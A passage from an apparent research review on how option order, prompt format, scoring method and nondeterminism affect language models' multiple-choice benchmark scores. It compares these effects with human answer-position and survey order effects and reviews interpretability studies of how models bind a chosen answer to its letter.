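An earlier study does cover option order. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave MMLU to four small instruction-tuned models and told them to reply with a single letter. For each question, they recorded the letter with the highest first-token probability and the option the model chose in its written reply. A fine-tuned Mistral model identified the chosen option in each reply, with about 99% accuracy on replies labelled by people.

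The option with the most probable letter often differed from the one the model gave in its written reply. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the letter probabilities at that point had little to do with its choice. Wang and colleagues then shuffled the options several times and measured how much each answer varied. Their measure, entropy, is 0 if the model picks the same option every time and 1 if it divides its picks evenly between two.

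| Model | First token differs from written answer | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

When the options were reordered, written answers had about 35% less entropy than first-token answers in three models. There was no difference in Mistral, whose first token usually matched its written answer. So in these models, the scoring method accounts for up to about a third of the variation measured under reordering, and most of the order effect remains. Reordering also changed written answers more than typos did.

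Some of the gain in steadiness may be of little use, because a refusal that never changes counts as a steady answer. Llama-2-7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios subject. First-token scoring doesn't record refusals, because it always assigns a letter.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sclar and colleagues, who found larger spreads when scoring generated answers than when scoring likelihoods. But their open models were mostly base models, which are less likely to reply in a set format. Letting a model write its answer helps only if the answer is clear and the software parses it correctly.

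### Leaderboard ranks

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested eleven open models on MMLU and found that changing the option order or scoring method could shift a model's leaderboard rank by up to eight places.

The paper's results table shows a larger change in ranking. Moving every correct answer to A raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 41.8% to 66.4% and took it from last place to first. Of the 55 pairs of models, 15 swapped order. Zheng and colleagues used the same extreme test.

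An ordinary shuffle of the answer options also changed the models' ranks. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth on three subjects whose questions the researchers had checked for options that refer to one another. This result is less reliable because each subject has only about 100 questions and most models scored between 28% and 40% after the shuffle, so small changes in accuracy could produce large changes in rank.

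One study compared three kinds of likelihood scoring. Symbol scoring, the usual method for MMLU, compares the probabilities of the option labels. Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the full option texts, adjusted for length. Cloze scoring attaches each option to the question separately, without showing the model the list of options, and compares the probabilities.

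Cloze scoring can't depend on answer order because the prompt doesn't list the answers, but it usually gave lower accuracy, and a question such as "Which of these is largest?" makes no sense without the list. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring as a compromise, but found that it doesn't make rankings fully robust either. By contrast, small changes to the instruction, such as ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:", left the ranks almost unchanged.

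*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) compares the size of these effects on one set of 3,679 questions, given to twelve open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3. The standard set-up used lettered options in their original order and read the answer from the model's reply. The table shows the average share of questions that a model answered correctly under every version when only one part of the set-up changed.

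| What varied | Versions | Right under every version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard set-up) | 1 | 75.2% |
| Option order | 6 | 59.8% |
| Prompt format | 4 | 39.6% |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31.4% |

Changing the scoring method had the largest effect, even though it had the fewest versions. But both alternatives to reading the model's reply used cloze prompts, which hide the answer options, so this row combines a change of scoring with a change of task. The prompt-format row is hard to interpret too, because one of the four formats also rewords the instruction and Parupudi does not separate wrong replies from unreadable ones.

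The option-order row is the hardest to attribute to scoring. Reordering the options doesn't change the labels or the requested answer format, so the scoring software should fail about equally often under every order. Yet about one in five correct answers became wrong under at least one of the other orders.

### The noise floor

A model can change its answer even when it receives the same prompt twice. The flip rate between such repeats is the noise floor, and only a higher flip rate when the order or format changes is evidence of sensitivity to that change.

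Testers can turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. Some noise usually remains because servers process requests in batches, and rounding varies slightly depending on which requests share a batch. If two tokens are almost tied, a small rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

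In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured how much replies vary when the same prompts are run again, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature zero on 3,380 questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Restarting the program and sending the same prompts changed the text of 24.6% of replies, the extracted answer in 3.0%, and whether the answer was scored as correct in 1.4%. Sending the questions to the server in a different order raised the share with a changed score to 1.7%. When Rane switched to calculations that don't depend on the other prompts in the batch, every reply was identical.

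Long replies have more chances to diverge. Changes to server settings that should not affect answers flipped the result on at most 0.4% of MMLU questions, but on 4.5% to 6.5% of the competition mathematics problems.

Commercial services and other hosted models can vary much more when the same prompt is repeated. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests ten times at temperature zero. GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of questions in a logic test, but on only 50% in a college mathematics test. The software they used to extract answers may have caused some of the changes. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed-ups, its output never varied.

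Variation between identical runs casts doubt on some of the largest order effects in the previous section. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka compared the best and worst order for each question and found a gap of 25 points for GPT-4 in professional law. Atil and colleagues computed the same kind of gap over ten identical runs and found 31 points for GPT-4o in professional accounting, from 57.8% to 89.0%. The models, questions and prompts differ, so the two gaps can't simply be subtracted. But a gap between the best and worst orders is weak evidence of an order effect unless the tester also reports the gap for repeated runs.

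This noise does not show up in average accuracy. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each question ten times with sampling turned on. At a temperature of 0.7, the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3-8B had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points between runs, but the model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on just 25% of questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share was 96%.

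The number of runs has to match when comparing a flip rate with the floor. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to every question 95% of the time and one particular alternative the other 5%, whatever the order. Then

$$P(\text{2 runs differ}) = 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$$

$$P(\text{6 runs not all equal}) = 1 - 0.95^6 - 0.05^6 \approx 26.5\%$$

A tester who found a flip rate of 30% over six answer orders, then subtracted the flip rate from two repeats of the same order, would attribute about 20 points to order. The right comparison subtracts the flip rate from six repeats, which leaves 3.5 points.

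Even a matched comparison can miss part of the effect, because noise and reordering tend to flip the same questions, and a question that already flips when repeated can't add another flip to the count when its answers are reordered. In Rane's experiment, the 10% of questions with the narrowest margins between the top two tokens accounted for 70% of the flips. Ok and colleagues found that questions that flip under reordering also tend to have a small gap between the two leading options.

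### Model judges also depend on their prompts

When a model judge replaces a fixed scoring rule, its verdicts may depend on how the tester words the instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items in *JudgeSense*. They sent each item with two instructions that ask for the same decision, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" and whether it is "accurate", and they sent each version twice. Subtracting the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between reworded ones shows how much rewording changes agreement beyond the variation between identical runs.

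| Task | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

These averages exclude judges that gave inconsistent answers to more than 10% of identical prompts. The researchers considered a loss important if it was at least 2 points. After they accounted for similarities between models from the same developer, only the first two losses were clearly larger than that. Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. The loss fell to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low.

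Their results also include a clear case of noise hiding sensitivity. One DeepSeek judge repeated its own coherence rating only 63.0% of the time when nothing changed, and 62.8% of the time when the instruction was reworded. The difference is just 0.2 points, but the judge was too noisy for this to show that it was insensitive to rewording.

Bellibatlu and colleagues present their work as a response to Hua and colleagues, but it does not overturn the earlier result. Checking a reply against a known answer is easier than rating coherence, and on the three multiple-choice tests the judge's verdicts matched the human ones almost perfectly. Hua and colleagues also gave the judge the same instructions for all twelve templates of a test. Different instructions might have raised or lowered all the scores, but they can't explain why the scores were so close together.

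The choice of judge still slightly affected the results. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. For the other six models, the standard deviations were nearly the same under both judges.

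## Whether people ignore the same changes

Gupta and colleagues argued that a true expert should get the same score whatever order the answers are in. That assumption is probably right about experts, but most test-takers have to guess some of the answers. Psychologists and survey researchers knew long before language models existed that order affects what people choose when they are unsure.

### Correct answers at the end of the list

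Universidad Nacional, Colombia's top public university, gives all applicants the same 120 multiple-choice questions in the same order. To prevent cheating, it prints several versions of the exam booklet, randomizing whether each correct answer appears at A, B, C or D. In *Innocuous Exam Features?*, Franco and Povea (2024) used the results of 95,873 applicants to measure how much the position of the correct answer affected their answers.

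Applicants got about 44% of questions right when the correct answer was at A, slightly fewer when it was at B or C, and 2.3 percentage points fewer when it was at D. The drop from A to D was 3.4 points for the weakest fifth of applicants and 1.4 points for the strongest fifth. Applicants were 3% less likely to get into their first-choice course if the share of mathematics answers at D in their booklet happened to be 6.7 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher.

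Answer position also has small effects in other exams. Hohensinn and Baghaei (2017), in *Does the position of response options in multiple-choice tests matter?*, found only very slight differences in difficulty between the four positions. *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* (2023) reports small but clear and systematic effects from two experiments in a Chilean national test with 195,715 examinees.

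Changing the order of the questions themselves seems to matter even less. Sideridis, Hamed and Jaffari (2023), in *The item position effects in international examinations*, compared five versions of a Saudi test for teachers. At first 11.1% of their comparisons were statistically significant, but none remained so after they corrected for the number of comparisons. (Some differences between men and women did survive the correction.)

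Models can show much larger gaps. In the MMLU experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the four models quoted earlier had gaps of 7 to 31 points between their best and worst slots, compared with 2.3 points for the Colombian applicants. But the human figure understates how much position affects individuals, because it averages over many applicants. If one applicant favours A and another favours C, their preferences partly cancel in the average, while each model's gap comes from that model alone.

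### Guessing on one question and on a whole test

People's preferences for certain answer positions look much stronger when they answer one question at a time. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess Where*, found that test-writers tend to hide the correct answer in the middle of the list and that test-takers tend to look for it there. On single questions, both groups preferred middle positions to end positions by as much as 3 or 4 to 1.

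Most of this preference for middle positions disappears over a whole test, partly because people spread their answers out. Someone who has just chosen C three times may hesitate to choose it again. Attali and Bar-Hillel report that about 55% of wrong answers in a typical four-option test are in the two middle positions, compared with 50% for an even split. That bias is still large enough to make questions easier when the correct answer is in the middle.

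A model usually receives each question in a separate prompt, so it can't see its earlier answers and balance them. It is therefore fairer to compare it with people answering a single question. At a 3 to 1 preference for middle slots over end slots, a person would pick each middle slot 37.5% of the time and each end slot 12.5%. When the question was hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked its most common slot 45.0% of the time and its least common 7.7%. Strong position bias in guesses is therefore not unique to language models.

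The human studies differ on which position people favour. Attali and Bar-Hillel found a preference for the middle, while the Colombian applicants did best when the correct answer came first. Franco and Povea suggest that applicants often stopped at the first option that looked right, or skimmed the end of the list when they were short of time. Guessing might explain part of the effect, but they don't think it explains all of it. They also looked at more than 15 million students who took the international PISA test or Brazil's school-leaving exam. In most countries, students chose the last option less often than the others. China and South Korea, the two top scorers, were exceptions.

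If applicants missed the correct answer more often at D because they never read that far, the resemblance to models is partly superficial. A language model processes the whole prompt before answering, so it can't stop reading at B. It may still give the last option too little weight, but for a different reason.

### Opinions without a correct answer

Survey researchers have studied order effects in questions about beliefs and values, which have no correct answers. They distinguish primacy effects, in which people choose an item more often because it is near the start of a list, from recency effects, in which they do so because it is near the end.

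Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, tested for primacy in the General Social Survey, a large American survey. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities and asked them to pick the three most desirable in a child. About a third of the respondents saw the list in reverse. These are some of the results:

| Quality | Place in usual order | Place in reverse order | Chosen, usual order | Chosen, reverse order |
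|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 9 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Reversing the list moved good manners from fifth to eleventh in popularity. Honesty lost 17 points but stayed first, as the margin account would predict for an option with a large lead.

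Krosnick and Alwin explain primacy by limited effort. People think hardest about the first items and are still thinking about them when they reach the later ones. They may also satisfice, taking the first acceptable answer instead of searching for the best. Satisficing should be most common when the list is long and several answers seem about equally good. The effects were stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. In that group, all six items at the two ends of the list shifted significantly, compared with one of the six among people with more education and larger vocabularies, although the second group was also smaller.

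The theory predicts the opposite effect when an interviewer reads the options aloud. Each new option interrupts the listener's thoughts about the one before, and the longest pause comes after the last, so the last option gets the most attention. The 1984 experiment did not test this because it used only printed cards. In *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992) warned that researchers had not clearly established when either effect occurs and that many findings seemed inconsistent.

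### Census questions for models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly census survey, to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. They put the answer options in many different orders while keeping the letters in sequence, and they measured how often each model chose A:

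$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{model chooses A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of options and the probability is an average over the orders. A model that always chose A would have an A-bias of 0.5 on a two-option question. All the models had a substantial A-bias, which was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

They then assigned letters to positions at random for five families of open models. Both letters and positions had significant effects on most questions, but letter bias was more common. Models therefore tended to choose A even when it wasn't the first option, which human primacy can't explain.

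Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models favoured A because it is a common first word in English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, which is even more common as a first word, and the small models switched their preference from A to I. When they used letters of roughly similar frequency, such as R, S and N, label bias became somewhat less common but position bias grew considerably, so the models still did not choose by content.

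The models may have had little basis for choosing an answer, because the survey asks for facts such as "this person's" sex and the prompt doesn't describe any person. Someone filling in the form would know these facts. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged out the order effects, base models spread their answers almost evenly over the options. Census respondents' answers are much less even on some questions. For example, most answer no when asked whether the person has given birth in the past year. These results therefore resemble those from tests with hidden or meaningless questions, and they are weak evidence about what models do when they know the answer.

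People may be biased for or against particular answer letters, but none of these exam studies could have detected it. In the Colombian exam, for example, D was always the last option, so the results can't show whether people disliked the letter or neglected the last position.

### Known survey effects, tried on models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, made 2,578 pairs of questions from an American opinion survey. Some pairs contained a change known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the options or adding a "don't know" option. In the others, they changed or rearranged letters within words, which they expected people to ignore. They collected 50 answers per question from each of nine models, all Llama-2 or GPT-3.5 variants.

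No model followed the human pattern on all five known effects, and every model's answers shifted significantly when only the spelling changed. Llama-2-70B came closest to people, but misspellings shifted its answers significantly on three of the five sets of questions. The Llama-2 chat models, trained partly on human ratings of their replies, reacted less than their base versions to the changes that sway people and more to misspellings. In 23 of the 29 cases where a misspelling significantly affected both a chat model and its base version, the effect was larger in the chat model.

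Tjuatja and colleagues took the human side of this comparison from earlier literature and did not give people the altered questions. To support the claim that scrambled letters are harmless, they cite research on word recognition, not on surveys. Misspellings also change the wording, so they are weak evidence about separators or spacing.

They also checked whether uncertain answers shifted more. Earlier survey research found that people who are confident in their opinions are less affected by changes to a question. In seven of the nine models, the size of the shift was unrelated to how much the model's answers to the original question varied.

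By contrast, a newer study, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), found that models generally changed their labels more between prompts on texts that three human coders had disagreed about than on texts that all three had labelled the same way. The prompts differed in substance, for example in whether they defined the concept, so the study didn't test formatting. It does suggest that some instability in models comes from cases that people also find hard.

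### The same instructions for both

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same altered instructions. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in it. For each task they tested people on a basic instruction and nine variants, with ten people per text and variant. Five open models answered 100 times per text. The researchers then compared the answers under each variant with those under the basic instruction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

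$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of answers that each label received and $H$ is entropy. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical.

People had a higher average divergence than models (0.32 compared with 0.22), but their divergence varied little between variants, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.14 for models. The higher average is probably noise, because only ten people answered for each text and variant, and the study did not measure a noise floor for them. The difference in standard deviations is better evidence that models are more sensitive, though some of the models' variation may come from differences among the five models.

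Two of the changes were meaningless or nearly so. Writing the labels in capitals had no significant effect on people in either task, but it measurably shifted the models' answers. Reversing the labels, so that the scale ran from "very offensive" down to "not offensive at all", had a significant effect on people ($p < 0.05$). About one of the 18 tests on people across the two tasks should pass that threshold by chance, but a real effect would fit the survey research. Shuffling the emotion labels, which have no natural order, had no significant effect on people.

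### Separators have not been tested on people

Li, Papay and Klinger also replaced the commas between labels with semicolons, but only for the models. No published study appears to have given people the same test with different separators or spacing and compared their scores. Some studies instead ask people to check altered questions. In *Brittlebench* (2026), three experts judged whether samples of altered questions could still be answered reliably with the original answer. Such checks show whether people consider a change harmless, but they don't test whether it would alter people's own answers.

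The contrast between people and models on formatting is therefore a matter of judgement, though the judgement seems safe for the largest effects. When Su and colleagues changed one character between examples, Llama-3.1-70B's score on everyday-knowledge questions moved by up to 40 points. It is hard to believe that an adult who can answer such questions would lose the ability because of a question mark. The human research shows no formatting effect close to this size, whereas both people and models tend to prefer certain answer positions when unsure.

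Intuition is unreliable for effects of a point or two. Few people would have expected the position of the right answer to affect university admissions. Layout can also matter. In a thesis on data annotation, Jacob Beck found that people labelled hate speech differently when the tasks were on one screen than when they were split across two.

Researchers have also misjudged how people respond to prompts. An earlier study found that models did about equally well with relevant and irrelevant instructions, and took this as a sign that they don't use instructions as people do. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) then gave people similar prompts in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* In one, an irrelevant remark about zoning appeared between a passage and a sentence, and the only answer choices were "Yes" and "No". People mostly ignored such remarks and judged whether the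 sentence followed from the passage, as the models had. They differed from most of the models only when the instruction clearly asked for a different task, which people did and the models often did not.

Testing directly how formatting affects people would be fairly simple. An exam board that already prints several booklets could vary the punctuation between them, as the Colombian university varies the position of the answers.

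## Measurements inside the models

Sclar and colleagues analyzed internal states and Su and colleagues ran an attention test, both without altering anything inside a model. Several studies of multiple-choice questions have altered a model's internals to see how its answer would change.

A language model has a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called the internal state, for every token. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from the states of earlier tokens into the state of the current one. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

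### Heads that look up the letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, gets from the right option to the right letter. They used six MMLU subjects on which the model does well. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, but 32 heads and 13 other components accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a prompt that had a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter.

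The most important group is the "correct letter" heads. At the last token of the prompt, they attend mostly to the label of the right option and raise the probability of that letter. A label comes before its option's text, and a token's state can't hold information from later tokens, so the state at label B can't show whether option B is right. Other heads, called content gatherers, copy information from the text of the right option to the last token. The correct letter heads then use this information to find the matching label.

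An attention head compares the last token's query, a list of numbers, with a similar list for each earlier token, called its key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that token. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. In that space, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. Four points can be equally far apart only in three or more dimensions, so this is about the smallest space that could keep the four labels equally distinct.

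The researchers then changed the prompts to test whether the three dimensions represent only an item's position in the list, in which case any labels should work, or the letters themselves, in which case only A to D should.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the heads |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | no significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels | a third to a half of the usual benefit remained |
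| Numbers as labels | the heads contributed almost nothing |

The heads therefore seem to use both an option's place in the list and its label. With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were weaker, which would leave the correct letter with a smaller lead. The result for number labels is harder to interpret because Chinchilla did badly with them even before patching.

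Some of the other heads mostly attended to one fixed letter, regardless of which answer was right. Heads like these could produce label bias, but Lieberum and colleagues didn't test that.

### When the letter is settled

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, traced layer by layer how three smaller open models choose an answer letter: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They gave a model the same question twice with the right answer in a different position each time, then copied the last token's state from one run into the other at a single layer. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 was enough to make the model give the other run's letter. A single attention head in that layer was responsible. Later layers mainly raised the probability of the letter already chosen.

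Unusual labels delayed the choice. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though those letters weren't in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the right symbol at layer 29, and Qwen made the same kind of switch at layer 23 of 28. When the labels were 1 to 4, Olmo gave almost no probability to A, B, C and D.

In a further test, the researchers kept the right answer in the same place and changed only the labels from letters to numbers. Layer 29 then became decisive. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's position and layer 29 encodes the symbol that belongs there.

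The same study separates knowledge from format with a task that requires almost no knowledge. The models are told that corn is yellow, then asked to pick its colour from four lettered options. Every model could name the colour when asked to write it, so a wrong letter must come from trouble with the multiple-choice format. Some models failed the multiple-choice task. The accuracy of a base version of Olmo rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, while the model still did poorly on harder tests.

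Even after the model had learned the format, the gap between the scores of the right letter and the others stayed small on tests where the fully trained base model was weak, even when it answered correctly. The margin account predicts that answers will flip in exactly these cases. But Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, so they didn't observe a flip.

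### Content first, label second

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked at earlier points in the prompt, before the model has to answer. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on a colour-copying task like the one above, but about an unnamed object, and on 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy.

They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a model's internal state. One probe used the state at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was right. It worked poorly in early layers and well from the middle layers on. Although they trained it only on science questions, it also picked the right colour every time in the middle and late layers. The models therefore seem to encode whether each option is right as soon as they have processed it.

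A second probe predicted which of the four options would win. In ordinary prompts the second option is always B, so the probe might have been detecting either the place or the letter. Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, left the contents where they were, and tested the same probe again:

| State examined | Predicts the winning place | Predicts the letter to output |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | well, in middle layers | poorly, in all layers |
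| Just before the answer | poorly, in late layers | almost perfectly, in late layers |

So information about the winning option appears before information about its letter. The researchers call the second step "binding" because it connects the chosen content to a symbol.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so they also patched the states. They took a clean prompt and an altered one in which two options had exchanged either labels or contents. Then they copied states from the clean run into the altered run and measured how far this restored the clean answer:

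$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for the clean prompt's answer letter. A value of 0 means that patching had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the score completely.

At the line breaks, they copied either the whole state or only the part that the first probe uses (the correctness signal). They copied it to the option with either the same content or the same label.

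| Model | What the two options exchanged | Signal, same content | Signal, same label | Whole state, same content | Whole state, same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | labels | -0.01 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | contents | -0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | labels | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | contents | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues infer from the two signal columns that the correctness signal is linked to the label. A simpler reading is that the signal just marks an option as correct, and the model outputs whatever label that option has. Suppose mercury is at B in the clean prompt, and mercury and iron exchange labels in the altered prompt, so the right answer becomes A. Mercury has a high signal in both runs, so copying its signal from the clean run to mercury in the altered run changes nothing. Copying by label instead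 gives the high signal to iron, which is now labelled B, and the model moves towards B. This would still be good evidence for two stages, because changing the mark changes the letter.

The results for whole states are harder to interpret. When the contents have moved, copying the states by content works much better than copying them by label in Llama, but copying by label works better in Qwen. The researchers report the Llama result as a general finding.

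The evidence that the model has already chosen an option by the end of the list is weaker. Wong and colleagues patched the part of the state that the second probe uses. Patching had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, and the effect rose sharply only at the final token, the opening bracket before the answer letter. The model may therefore mark each option early and compare the marks only when it has to answer. Or it may choose an option early but store the choice in a part of the state that the probe missed.

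### One question through both stages

In the liquid metal example, with iron, mercury, copper and tin at A to D, a model that works as these studies suggest would process the question and then each option in turn. Its state would contain a strong correctness signal after "Mercury" and a weak one after each of the other three options. At "Answer:", attention heads would use these signals to find the second place in the list, look up its label and raise the probability of B.

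Now move mercury to D. The right content is the same, but the reordering could cause an error at either stage:

| Stage | What should happen | How reordering could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the options | mercury gets the strongest signal | the signals change, because each option now follows different text |
| Binding to a label | the model finds the fourth label and outputs D | a preference for another letter or place outweighs the signal |

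The first kind of harm is possible because the model processes text from left to right. Mercury has no other option before it when it is at A, but three when it is at D. Wong and colleagues found that the internal states at the first label differed from those at the other labels, perhaps because there is no list yet at the first label.

Changing only the labels should mostly cause harm at the second stage. The stages aren't fully separate, because shuffling the labels also substantially changed the states at the label tokens in Qwen3-8B. Llama's states depended more on the order of the list.

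In the margin account, a slot's bonus could enter at either stage, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. A direct test would check whether the correctness signals also flip on questions whose answers flip. Wong and colleagues did not study position bias, so their results don't settle this.

### A passage that comes too late

Putting the reading passage last, another kind of reordering, can clearly damage the first stage. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on reading questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. With the passage last, the models did about as well as with no passage.

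Models could repeat the options at least as accurately when these came before the passage as when they came after it, so the models hadn't forgotten the options. They probably did worse with the options first because they processed them before having any information from the passage, so their internal representations of the options couldn't reflect which one the passage supports. Older models that process text in both directions performed almost equally well with either order.

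Patching supports this explanation. When Ok and Lee replaced the options' states with those from a run where the passage came first, accuracy rose by 6.0 points. When they put the passage first but blocked information from passing from it to the options, accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.5%. That is well below the 54.5% accuracy when the passage came last, so the blocking probably also disrupted the model in other ways.

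The study shows that a model can have all the information in its prompt and still use it badly because of the order. Moving a whole passage is a bigger change than shuffling four options, though, and the study doesn't show that shuffling hurts performance as much.

### Right answers that don't come out

When a model fails at the second stage, the right answer should be present inside it even though its output is wrong. Results from the smaller Chinchilla models hint at this. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when Lieberum and colleagues compared the letters and 32% when they compared the texts of the options. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%, respectively. The smaller model seems to have had some knowledge that it couldn't express as a letter, though not much, since guessing gives 25%.

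Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, found much larger differences. They took the answer from a single attention head in the middle of the model, choosing the option whose closing line break best matched the head's query. They tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows results, in percent, for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B without few-shot examples. "Both orders" is the share of questions answered correctly both before and after a random shuffle.

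| Test | Output, one order | Output, both orders | Head, one order | Head, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.2 | 22.5 | 64.0 | 54.3 |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 80.7 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 78.6 |
| HaluDialogue (replies in a conversation) | 51.5 | 36.6 | 56.1 | 41.1 |
| MMLU | 59.1 | 48.6 | 62.5 | 50.7 |

On HellaSwag, only 57% of the output's correct answers stayed correct after the shuffle, compared with 85% of the head's. Much of the order effect on HellaSwag must therefore arise after the middle layers. On MMLU, the head was slightly more accurate than the output but no more stable, with 81% of its correct answers staying correct, compared with 82% of the output's. If the head reasonably reflects what the model has computed by the middle layers, the order had already affected how the model evaluated the MMLU options by that point.

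The comparison gave the heads one advantage, because the researchers used about 500 questions with known answers to pick the best head for each test, and picked again after the shuffle. The output had no equivalent selection step, and few-shot examples narrowed its disadvantage. The researchers had also added "None of the above" and "I don't know" to every question. Neither was ever correct, and the model may have chosen them in some of its output.

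The model's answer depends on these heads, since switching off the whole group in Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy almost to chance. But the heads sometimes favoured certain options too, so they aren't an unbiased measure of what the model knows.

### Signs of truth in altered text

All these studies assume that the model forms a usable signal of the right answer. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether that signal persists when the text looks unfamiliar. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They measured success by the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, this probability was at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form.

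The probes did worse when the researchers added typos or stray punctuation to the statements, rearranged their words or translated them. Only the punctuation comes close to a pure change of format, and it was drastic, with a stray mark every 5 to 25 characters, often inside a word. For typos, punctuation and word order, the drop in performance grew with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to the model. Negating the statements, which reverses their truth but keeps the text ordinary, did not hurt the probes that used internal states.

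Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered set, so the failure of an old probe on new data can't fully explain the decline. The decline was about as steep on MMLU questions that the model normally answers correctly. They conclude that the model's knowledge is brittle, and not only its expression of that knowledge. However, they used the original statements to choose which layer to probe. If altered text takes more layers to process, as unusual labels did in Olmo, the signal might have appeared in a later layer than the one they probed.

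The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B, with a slope of -1.53 on the simple statements, and nearly flat in Gemma-3 4B, at -0.07. These differences are hard to interpret because the slope is the loss in the probe's success divided by the rise in perplexity, so a model whose perplexity rises only a little can have a steep slope without losing more of the signal. When the researchers instead asked the Llama models whether each statement was correct and used the answer probabilities, larger models were slightly more robust.

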